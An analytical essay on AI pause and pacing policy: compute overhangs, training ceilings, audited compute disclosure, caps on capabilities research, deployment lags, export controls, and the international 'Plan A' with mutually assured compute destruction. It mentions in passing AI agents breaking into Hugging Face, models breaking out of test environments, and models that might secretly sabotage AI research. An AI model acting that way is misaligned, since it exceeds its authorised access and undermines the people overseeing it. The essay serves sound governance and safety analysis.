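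The objection will also get stronger if developers keep growing faster than the rest of the market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says the top companies may use a much larger share of the world's supply within a few years. Chip makers would then depend more on those companies' plans. The question remains open even among people who favour slowing down. In September 2026, *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* asked whether a plan to pace AI would also need to limit the accumulation of chips.

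### Harmful, or less helpful than hoped?

People who argue about overhangs often don't distinguish between a pause that does harm and one that does less good than its supporters expect. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent without a pause and 10 per cent with a pause followed by gradual progress. If a sudden jump in progress after the pause adds five percentage points to the risk, the pause has still reduced it from 20 to 15 per cent. The pause increases the risk only if the jump adds more than ten points.

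A pause can still delay dangerous AI even if developers fully catch up afterward. If dangerous AI would have arrived in one year, a two-year pause on large runs delays it by at least a year, provided that smaller runs can't produce it. If it would have arrived in five years, the pause doesn't delay it in the catch-up model, and developers have had less practice with the models that come before it. In the resume model, the pause delays it by two years in both cases. A pause therefore makes more sense for people who think dangerous AI is close.

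The value of the delay depends mainly on how much safety research it produces. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that a developer that devoted all its compute to it would halve the danger of later models about every three months. After a year, the danger would fall to about an eighteenth of its original level, so a jump would have to make development 18 times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, a jump that made development a third more dangerous would cancel the benefit.

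Belrose argues, in effect, that safety research achieves little without advanced models. OpenAI said in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Pachocki gives the example of monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which is one of the company's most important safety tools. Advances in reasoning models made this possible, so a pause in 2022 would probably have delayed the tool as well as the danger. But this argument against pausing was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because safety researchers already have models that reason at length, work for days and sometimes break out of their test environments. They could study those models for a long time before running out of problems.

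A jump might even lower the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, using a model adds risk every month, and building a more capable one adds risk at every step. A developer with extra chips passes through the later stages faster, so it spends fewer months using the most dangerous models. In the paper's scenario, which starts from a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a 12-month pause at the beginning cuts the risk by nearly five percentage points even if researchers learn nothing about safety. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the developer spends the year using a more dangerous model.

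This result assumes that going faster doesn't make any single step more dangerous, which the critics dispute. A company in a hurry might train the next model before it had finished testing the last one. So the calculation doesn't refute the critics, but it does show that suddenness alone doesn't make a jump worse. They have to establish that the lack of time would lead developers, governments or the public to handle each new model less safely.

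### How high should a ceiling be?

Most proposals for a pause would cap the compute that anyone may use in a training run, rather than stop all AI research. The level of the cap affects both the delay and the later jump.

In the 2023 debate, the usual proposal was to ban models trained with more compute than GPT-4. If governments had imposed this ban and lifted it in September 2026, with the supply of chips growing as it did, developers could then have increased training compute 47-fold in one jump, to a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Safety researchers would have spent those years with models no larger than GPT-4. Such a low ceiling also becomes harder to enforce as chips get cheaper, because more people can afford to break it.

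A limit of 10²⁸ FLOP would be about ten times the largest run so far, and at the present rate of growth developers would reach it in about a year and a half. In the meantime they would gain experience with larger runs, and less unused compute would build up. Few companies could exceed the limit, and inspectors would have fewer runs to look for.

But dangerous models might appear below a fixed compute ceiling. Anthropic says most of the models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Better methods also let developers achieve more with the same compute. If methods keep improving 3.5-fold a year, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two years' time will achieve what would take about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP today. Measured in orders of magnitude, the combined progress from compute and methods would continue at a little under half its recent pace, so in practice a fixed ceiling is closer to pacing progress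 than to pausing it.

### Should research on methods stop too?

A government that wanted a real pause would have to stop the improvement in methods as well. One way would be to limit the compute that companies use for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models progress in methods as dependent on the growth of experimental compute. In that model, progress would fade within months to years if that growth stopped. The model leaves out researchers' own work. If researchers can make up for a lack of chips, as some economic estimates suggest, methods would keep improving for longer.

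Stopping this research would lengthen the delay but could also make the jump larger. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats investment, hardware and software as three reserves that developers can draw on. Holding one back leaves more of it to use later, while the others keep growing. If software stands still for five years, the first AI that can do AI research will have far more hardware to run on and many easy software improvements left to make. In this model, pausing software research could therefore greatly increase the top speed of later progress, especially if AGI is close.

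A ceiling that still allows research on methods delays progress less than one that stops this research too, but people see the improvements as they happen, in models small enough to be legal. This is better for anyone whose main fear is a sudden jump. Those who think AI will be dangerous however gradually it arrives have more reason to stop research on methods as well.

### Lifting a ceiling in steps

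A pause leads to a jump only if it ends abruptly. Stein-Perlman listed several ways this could happen: a law might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it because the public had lost interest or a rival country had made a frightening advance. Stein-Perlman advised planning from the start for what comes after the limit, for example by requiring safety tests on large training runs or by raising the limit gradually.

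Suppose a ceiling has held the largest training run at 10²⁷ FLOP for two years, and developers could now do a run 25 times as large. The government then triples the ceiling every four months, as long as the models trained at the previous level pass their safety tests. Developers would return to the old trend after six steps, in about two years. Each step would equal about eight months of normal growth, which avoids a 25-fold jump, but progress would still be much faster than before the pause. Four months is also very little time to train a model, test it and act on the results.

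If the government tripled the ceiling every eight months instead, compute would grow about fivefold a year, its old rate, and developers would never catch up. The law would make progress follow the resume model rather than the catch-up model. But the unused compute would still exist, so if the law collapsed halfway through, developers would make much the same jump as if the ceiling had ended all at once. Raising the ceiling in steps therefore makes a jump less likely but doesn't reduce how large it could be.

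A ceiling can also rise from the start. If it doubles every year when developers could otherwise manage a fivefold increase each year, the gap between what they do and what they could do grows 2.5-fold a year. After three years the gap is about 16-fold, compared with 125-fold under a fixed ceiling.

Belrose doubted that governments would follow any careful schedule, because rivals outside the pause would keep getting closer. A rival inside the pause could also cheat. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that growing compute could cut the time a cheating country needs to catch up from 12 months to less than six over a two-year pause. The risk of rivals catching up is a serious objection to long freezes, which create the most pressure to abandon them. It has less force against a ceiling that is already rising, because companies and governments gain less by abandoning it.

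### Pausing only when models become dangerous

The other way to limit the build-up is to pause later. Under a conditional pause, developers continue until tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other computers without help, and then stop until they can show that their safeguards are good enough. Alexander describes a similar "surgical pause", which would start just before AI became dangerous and end just before a less careful rival caught up. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the risks of AI against its benefits to people alive today. He finds that, under many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, though a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

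A late pause has clear advantages. Safety researchers get the most capable models to study, less unused compute builds up beforehand, and more people are likely to support a halt once the danger is visible. A late pause also resembles what OpenAI did in August 2026, when it restricted Astra because of evidence about that model and let most other research continue.

The timing is difficult, though, because tests may miss a dangerous ability and nobody knows exactly how far behind a rival is. Extra chips also speed up progress more once AI can carry out AI research. In the scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 12-month pause that starts a year into the 18-month period squeezes the last six months of progress into a little over three. AI overtakes the best human experts during those months, so a late pause would need a controlled ending even more than an early one.

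## Which national policies could reduce the risk?

The main American proposals of 2026 would restrict what AI developers do with their chips, and none would reduce the number of chips developers own. The restrictions would slow progress while they lasted but leave most of the hardware ready for a fast restart. The proposals differ mainly in how well outsiders could verify compliance and how much unused computing capacity would build up while the rules were in force.

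### How pacing became a live policy

Calls to pace AI development spread after 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's Sam Altman said developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare for what new models can do, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week after the disclosure, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at first, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories wanted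 the means to slow down later and were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

The government was already restricting finished models, while the letter was about the pace of development. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar abilities in it.

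In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down now. AI's growing ability to build its own successors had sped up progress since about the summer, and Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. An extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

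Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic promised to allow this whatever its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits, with help from their governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

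On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how quickly companies could use new models to build better ones (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its security and make it behave more reliably, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

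### A limit on capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had already suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, another way of expressing pretraining loss. In Kaplan's summary, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross a limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

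Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he objected that developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which loss leaves out. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much they could gain that way. It studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about half as fast as the record score among all such models. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

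Developers can get around a limit on training compute by using compute more efficiently. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity was a much better measure than compute alone, though perhaps not the right one for pacing.

A perplexity limit would let part of the overhang build up. While it held, developers would keep improving reinforcement learning, buying chips and finding better pretraining methods. If regulators then relaxed it, developers could pretrain a much better model and immediately apply everything they had learned about reinforcement learning to it. This resembles gw's explanation of OpenAI's jump in March 2026, which is that pretraining caught up after two slow years. Relaxing the limit in small steps would make the jumps smaller, as it would with a ceiling on compute.

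In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that everyone was discussing pacing but "no one knows what that means". The AI Futures Project gives the most detailed answers, which are mainly about how companies use their chips.

### Audited disclosure of compute

The project's first step is for companies to report regularly what their chips are doing and for independent auditors to check the reports. Disclosure restricts nothing by itself, but Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every other rule depends on it, because a company could otherwise obey a rule on the chips that auditors watch and break it on the others. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs"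 to AI research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how the reports would work. The company logs the user, chip type and number of hours for every job on its chips, and for many jobs the model and data too. Staff and AI systems sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. A job that helps both capability and safety counts as capabilities research, so a company can't exempt a training run by pointing out its safety benefits. The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publishes the totals.

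A sample report shows 64 per cent of compute going to capabilities research, 19 per cent to customers, 4 per cent to screening for misuse, 4 per cent to other research and 7 per cent idle. These numbers illustrate the format and do not describe a real company.

Anthropic has released some real figures on how it uses its compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* shows how it divided its research compute over a short period. Safety work took about 6 per cent in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These are Anthropic's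 own estimates, although it plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such figures.

Auditors would find it hard to catch a company that wanted to cheat. Dean and Larsen (2026) concede, in the longer version on their website, that basic auditing isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company allowed to use 15 per cent for capabilities research could use 21 per cent undetected, which is 40 per cent more than the rule allows.

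Requiring developers to disclose how they use their compute would make an overhang much easier to see, though it wouldn't shrink it. Outsiders now have to use chip sales and leaked or published accounts to estimate how much compute a developer could divert to research. Frequent audited reports would show any shift of chips from serving customers to research. But they would also show rivals how close they are to each other, which can make developers less careful when small leads decide the race.

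### Minimum shares and caps

Once auditors can see how a company uses its chips, a government can regulate how much compute goes to each use. Soon after the July letter, the AI Futures Project suggested that companies devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making AI more capable. Raising the minimum for customers to 100 per cent would amount to a pause.

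Both minimums have loopholes. A company could sell computing time to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data, then buy the data back. The project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. Safety research is harder to police, because much of it also makes models more capable. The project would make companies publish the code and results, with a few exceptions for secrets such as a model's design. A company that did capabilities research with this compute would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But researchers might avoid testing the company's best methods if they had to publish them. The project would start with a safety minimum of about 5 per cent and raise it if the arrangement worked.

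Larsen and Dean's newer, simpler version has a single cap on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

The earlier estimates of how research speed depends on compute suggest roughly how much the cap would slow research. Cutting capabilities research from 64 to 15 per cent of a company's chips would reduce the compute available for that research by a factor of 4.3. If research speed is proportional to compute to the power 0.4, research would slow by a factor of 1.8. With a power of 0.7, it would slow by a factor of 2.8.

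The effect would fade if the company kept buying chips. If its stock grew three- or fourfold a year, 15 per cent of it would equal 64 per cent of the original stock after 13 to 16 months. The company would then have as much compute for capabilities research as it had before the cap, though far less than it would have had without one. A cap on shares therefore lets the permitted amount of compute rise with the stock. The reserve of compute above the cap also grows, but its ratio to the permitted amount stays the same.

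Engineers could probably move this reserve of chips from serving customers back to research within days of the cap's repeal. The company could then increase its capabilities research more than fourfold without buying anything. It would also have earned more from customers while the cap was in force, and might have spent the money on more chips.

A cap may not limit the largest training runs. If final runs take about a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they would use about 6 per cent of all compute in Larsen and Dean's example. Under a 15 per cent cap, a company could keep these runs and cut its experiments. The cap would then slow the search for better methods more than the growth of models. A government worried about a sudden increase in the size of training runs would also need a compute ceiling.

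The AI Futures Project worries instead that most of the extra time from fixed shares would come early, while AI is still fairly weak. A delay is more useful later, when the risks are higher and safety researchers have smarter AI to help them.

### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

Governments could also let companies build better models but make them wait before using those models for AI research. The AI Futures Project proposed that only models at least nine months old should carry out or assist with this work. Auditors would have to inspect what models do inside the company and decide which tasks count as AI research. The project thinks this is feasible with practice, but exceptions for safety research would give companies an opportunity to cheat.

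The more AI speeds up AI research, the more effect such a rule has. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible therefore have little reason to oppose the rule, since they would expect it to change little. The rule would also let the public use a model before it starts helping to build its successors, and delay when a model could secretly sabotage that work. In July, AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of Anthropic's research compute, so the rule would restrict less now than it would later.

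Amodei favours a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a model "with significantly greater capabilities" is allowed to help improve later ones. Anthropic is currently trying a 14-day wait. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate what these measures would achieve. The table gives the median estimates, which are very uncertain, along with Larsen and Dean's estimate for the cap.

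| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | About 1 year to an intelligence explosion |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

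The estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait is generous because it assumes the rule covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only significantly better models, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its research model in steps too small to count as significant.

The last row is directly relevant to overhangs. Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks but kept doing research, and in Lifland's model it makes up nearly all the lost time. Lifland suspects that the model underestimates the delay a little, but even if the delay were two weeks, Anthropic would have made up two thirds of the lost time. Postponing one run while everything else continues is a poor way to slow AI down.

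Neither waiting rule shrinks the hardware overhang, but less spare training compute would build up than under a fixed ceiling, because companies could still enlarge their training runs. If a government suddenly abolished a nine-month rule, however, a company could replace all the AI models doing its research with ones nine months newer, on chips it already had. At the recent rate of improvement, the newer models would score about 11 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Under a 60-day rule, the difference would be two or three points.

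In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged caps about as good as waiting rules or slightly better, and preferred to combine them. A cap would slow research immediately, while a waiting rule would matter more as AI took over the work.

California may be the first to try combining a research cap with a waiting period. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill introduced in December 2026 that contains both, starting in April 2027. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. During the waiting period, a developer could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security.

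### Power to block a model

Amodei also wants the government to be able to stop companies from training, using or releasing models that pose an unacceptable risk. In an example of such a limit from the AI Futures Project, independent assessors with full access to each company would estimate the chance that its work causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the company to keep that chance below about 1 per cent a month. The project admitted that this is "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

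A limit on risk rewards companies for reducing danger, for example by choosing a less efficient but safer design, whereas a cap applies equally to careful and careless research. The project originally considered a risk limit the best regime if governments could run it well. By December, Lifland preferred caps for now, partly because nobody can yet assess the risks reliably. Companies would pressure assessors to declare their models safe, and a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked.

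Blocking a model would create an overhang if the company kept its chips and continued its research. Once it satisfied the assessors, it could resume with better methods and more hardware than when it stopped. Assessors would therefore have to judge the risk of the restart as well as that of the blocked model.

### Chip export controls

Export controls restrict what Chinese developers can buy or rent, but don't restrict American developers. Amodei's September plan pairs them with talks on safety. The US government enforces the controls through licences, but Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Enforcement depends partly on data-centre owners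 knowing who their customers really are.

Chip export controls reduce the compute that Chinese developers could divert to a large training run. They probably do little to reduce the world's total, because other buyers want every chip during a shortage. Most of the compute that could be diverted ends up with American companies and their allies instead. In the race model, this makes the leader's position safer only if the leader uses its longer lead to be careful.

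A sudden end to the controls could also cause a jump. Chinese developers would have spent years learning to work with scarce hardware, and could apply those methods to any chips they could rent. Anthropic took over Colossus 1 within about two months, so renting could have an effect long before new Chinese factories did.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

The most common objection to all the domestic rules is that China would not follow them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause," and added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). President Trump has also rejected a slowdown, and China's government dismissed the American calls for one as "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

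Parrack replies that the United States has enough of a lead to pace AI, with about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If China used half its compute for research, the United States could match that with less than 6 per cent of its own, or double that amount with 11 per cent. It could use the rest to run AI systems, do safety research and protect its laboratories from spies.

The argument is strong for each country as a whole but weaker for individual companies. The table assumes that the American side obeys a 15 per cent cap, the Chinese side spends half its compute on research, and both have equally good AI. It also assumes that research speed depends on the square root of compute, which is close to Parrack's estimate.

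| Competitors | American compute relative to Chinese | American research compute relative to Chinese | American research speed relative to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two countries | 9 times | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| A leading company from each | 3.5 times | About equal | About equal |
| A leading American company and a pooled Chinese project | About equal | 0.3 times | About half |

The last row contains the most serious objection to the argument, which Parrack lists first. The objection assumes that pooling would help China as much as the United States. The American government could respond with its own pool, but it would need time and legal authority.

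Parrack's second objection is that export controls might fail. The nine-to-one ratio would have to drop to about 3.3 to one before a capped United States had no more research compute than China. The country as a whole has a large margin, but a leading American company under the cap is already close to even with its Chinese counterpart, so a much smaller drop would put it behind.

Parrack's third objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Having more chips makes up for slower research only while both sides get similar work out of each chip. If a Chinese developer found a much better method during the slowdown, the ratio of chips would understate that developer's strength.

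If the government lifted a cap on the chips used for research, an American company could move the chips serving its customers back to research within days. This makes a cap much less risky for a country that fears falling behind, but it also makes the cap much less reliable as protection against a sudden jump. The government would have the strongest reason to lift the cap during a race, when companies would also be under the most pressure to hurry.

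### Does pacing serve the leading companies?

Some critics suspect that the companies want a slowdown for their own benefit. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", an accusation that companies ask for rules that they can meet and smaller rivals can't. Thompson also thinks a slowdown would benefit the leading companies commercially, but accepts that Amodei is sincere about safety. Thompson still rejects the underlying fear, and doubts that anyone can foresee the future well enough to justify such restrictions.

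In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. Karpf wants regulation but doesn't trust the industry to write it. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing down, and was about to sell shares to the public.

A cap on capabilities research could be profitable for a while. In Larsen and Dean's example, pacing raises the share of compute that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent, so the company has 2.7 times as much capacity to sell during a shortage. If every company keeps the same proportion of its chips for research, the company with the most chips also has the most research compute, which makes it harder for a rival to overtake it.

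But the details of a rule can reduce this advantage. California's bill exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion a year on frontier research, so it would slow the leaders but not their small competitors. Rules on embedded evaluators and risk assessments could favour large companies more, because small ones would find it harder to pay for the staff.

The criticism is most convincing for measures that the companies choose themselves. Anthropic's six-week delay may gain only a few days, and a limit on perplexity would still allow reinforcement learning. A binding cap that outsiders could check would deprive the companies of more of what they want from research, whatever their reasons for supporting the cap.

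### Is national pacing enough?

The AI Futures Project supports much of Amodei's plan but thinks he asks for too little. Amodei believes good choices can make the risks of AI very small, and says little in the November essay about agreements with other countries. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China.

Lifland proposes that the United States stop AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Larsen and Dean also see their cap as temporary. They consider a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up a lasting arrangement.

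If the United States acted alone, it might not be able to use even that full year without falling behind China. If Chinese models are about eight months behind and China kept its present pace, a one-year delay would put China ahead by about four months. China's lead would be smaller, or might not appear at all, if Chinese developers also slowed down because they had no better American models to copy.

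## Could an international limit store up a worse jump?

An international limit on AI could set up a bigger jump than the one it prevented if it held back methods while factories kept making chips. The most detailed plan for such a limit would restrict methods but let chip production continue. It acknowledges that if the deal collapsed, progress would be faster than if there had never been a deal. As a safeguard, it proposes that the United States and China each be able to destroy the other's newest data centres.

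### How Plan A works

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the two countries delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends the plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) gives the timetable. In 2029 the two governments declare their AI chips, let each other's inspectors in and pause new training runs. By the end of that year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute. Research resumes in 2030, nearly all of it in public. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, developers stop increasing its capabilities until 2040 so that researchers can work on safety.

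After 2030, progress comes mainly from larger training runs. Companies are still allowed to look for better methods, but they have to publish what they find, and an international body decides which methods are too dangerous to use. The stock of chips keeps growing and reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, about 1,200 times the likely world total at the end of 2026.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explained this choice in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He said that people can't uninvent a method the way they can destroy a data centre. Making a familiar kind of model bigger is also less likely to defeat existing safety techniques than changing how the model works. And a safe design might need ten times as much compute as an unsafe one, which would be easier to provide if chips were plentiful.

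The authors don't want to go much slower because they doubt the deal would last. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, pointed out that the START nuclear arms treaties lasted a few decades and the Iran nuclear deal barely two years. The naval treaties between the world wars limited battleships for about 14 years. Alexander concluded that the two countries should plan to get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

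### The dry tinder objection

In Forethought's essay on the plan, Tom Davidson compared it to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry tinder. By the plan's figures, the world's AI compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, about 100-fold in total. It grows roughly another 100-fold over the next seven years, one at the same rate and six slower, so by 2040 there is about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030.

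The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion five times as fast. By that estimate, if the limit collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 5², or 25, times as fast as in 2030. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be 5⁴, or about 600, times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

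These figures come from raising compute to the power 0.7, the highest of the estimates compared earlier. The table adds results for 0.5. A reader of Forethought's essay also objected that some steps take the same time however many chips are used. The last column shows the results if such steps make up 5 per cent of the original year, or about 18 days, a share chosen purely for illustration.

| Year of collapse | Compute compared with 2030 | Power | Speed-up | Length of a one-year explosion | Length if 18 days can't be shortened |
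|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 0.7 | 25 times | 15 days | 32 days |
| 2033 | 100 times | 0.5 | 10 times | 37 days | 53 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 0.7 | about 600 times | 14 hours | 19 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 0.5 | 100 times | 4 days | 22 days |

If even a small share of the steps take a fixed amount of time, the explosion takes weeks, and the last factor of 100 in compute makes much less difference than the first. Davidson's figure of a single day is hard to believe, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Kokotajlo's own estimate is that a developer a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, which is close to the figures for that year.

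Unused research methods would build up along with the chips. By the time the deal collapsed, companies would have published years of methods that the international body had forbidden them to use. A country that left the deal could apply these tested methods at once, and with more hardware.

Davidson thinks the extra compute might even cause an explosion that would not have happened without a deal, because a shortage of chips for experiments might otherwise have kept progress gradual.

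### More projects that could break out

The number of organisations able to make the jump would grow along with the compute. By 2033, anyone with 1 per cent of the world's AI chips would have as much compute as the whole world had in 2030. By 2040, 0.01 per cent would be enough. Because the deal makes research public, these organisations would also know how the best models work.

Each government would have a reason to move first. If an intelligence explosion takes a year, a government that discovers a rival's explosion after two weeks can still negotiate, retaliate or try to catch up. If the explosion takes only two weeks, the rival has already finished by then. A government that expects another to break the deal may therefore break it first, even if it would have preferred that nobody did.

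The risk rises quickly with the number of projects. If two projects each had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of breaking out, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years would be 18 per cent. With 20 such projects, it would be 87 per cent.

Kokotajlo nevertheless considers the spread of AI an advantage, because it stops one company or government from gaining a monopoly. A project that broke out with 1 per cent of the world's chips would face rivals who held the other 99 per cent. They could easily outpace it, but only if they noticed and reacted in time.

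### Destroying the data centres

The plan's remedy is *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could seize or destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada, within reach of American forces. The chips would also need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. Only hardware built after the deal would be at risk, so losing it would return the two countries to roughly the amount of compute they had when they signed.

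This works only if a country discovers a breakout quickly. Kokotajlo wants research data centres to publish records of their activity in real time, because auditors who came once a month could miss most of an explosion. Davidson fears that even a few days might be too long, and doubts that monitoring could be reliable enough against a determined government. But if the steps that can't be shortened mean an explosion takes at least three weeks, a rival that notices after three days still has most of that time left.

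The plan's modellers worry less about secret projects that use hidden chips. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one participant in the modelling said such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading developers had before the deal. The modellers estimated around a 10 per cent chance that it would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.

The rival then has to act quickly. Withholding a code could stop the chips almost at once, while seizing a data centre would take longer and might start a battle. Shutting down another power's compute gets harder when there are more than two powers. If Europe caught up, it would probably have some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could not shut down all of Europe's compute without China's help, so it would have to rely on its main rival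 for its own security.

Finally, the rival has to be willing to act, which is Davidson's greatest concern. A country that destroyed the cheat's data centres would expect to lose its own. It might also have to destroy the chip factories and robots built under the deal, or the cheat could soon replace what it had lost. In the scenario, AI and robots do about 20 per cent of all work by economic value in 2032 and about 85 per cent in 2035, when enforcing the deal would mean wrecking most of the economy.

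Suppose that losing its data centres would be a tenth as bad for a country as losing control of its future, and that destroying the rival's data centres would certainly stop the breakout. The country should then attack if it thinks the breakout has more than a 10 per cent chance of ending in that loss of control. Once the economy depends on AI and losing the data centres would be half as bad, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. The threat to attack would therefore become less believable while the jump it is meant to prevent grew larger.

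Kokotajlo agrees that the consequences would be severe and thinks they should be, because otherwise countries might destroy each other's data centres over a tariff. He thinks a government that decides not to act must have concluded that the breakout will probably turn out well. Even if that judgement is wrong, the world will have had several more years of safety research than in a race.

This reply works only if governments' fears match the real danger. Kokotajlo describes a case in which they might not. A new American president favours AI, safety research has made genuine progress, and companies say they now know how to build superintelligence safely. Other governments doubt this, but not strongly enough to ruin their economies over it. If the companies are wrong, the jump happens with all the compute that the deal allowed to accumulate.

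### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison

The name of the remedy recalls *mutually assured destruction*, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other would strike back. Under Plan A, destruction is the punishment for breaking the deal, so fear of retaliation discourages countries from enforcing the deal as well as from breaking it. For example, if the United States broke the deal and China did nothing, both countries would keep their data centres.

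A country that has suffered a nuclear attack may also have little left to lose by striking back, whereas one that catches its rival breaking the deal still has its whole economy and has to give up much of it to prevent something that may never happen.

China would have a further reason to hesitate before enforcing the deal. Davidson points out that the plan allows the United States 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20 per cent. Of the hardware kept from before the deal, the United States would have 80 per cent and China 8 per cent, and neither side could destroy the other's. Enforcement would therefore take China from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. American developers would also keep whatever they had learned before their data centres shut down.

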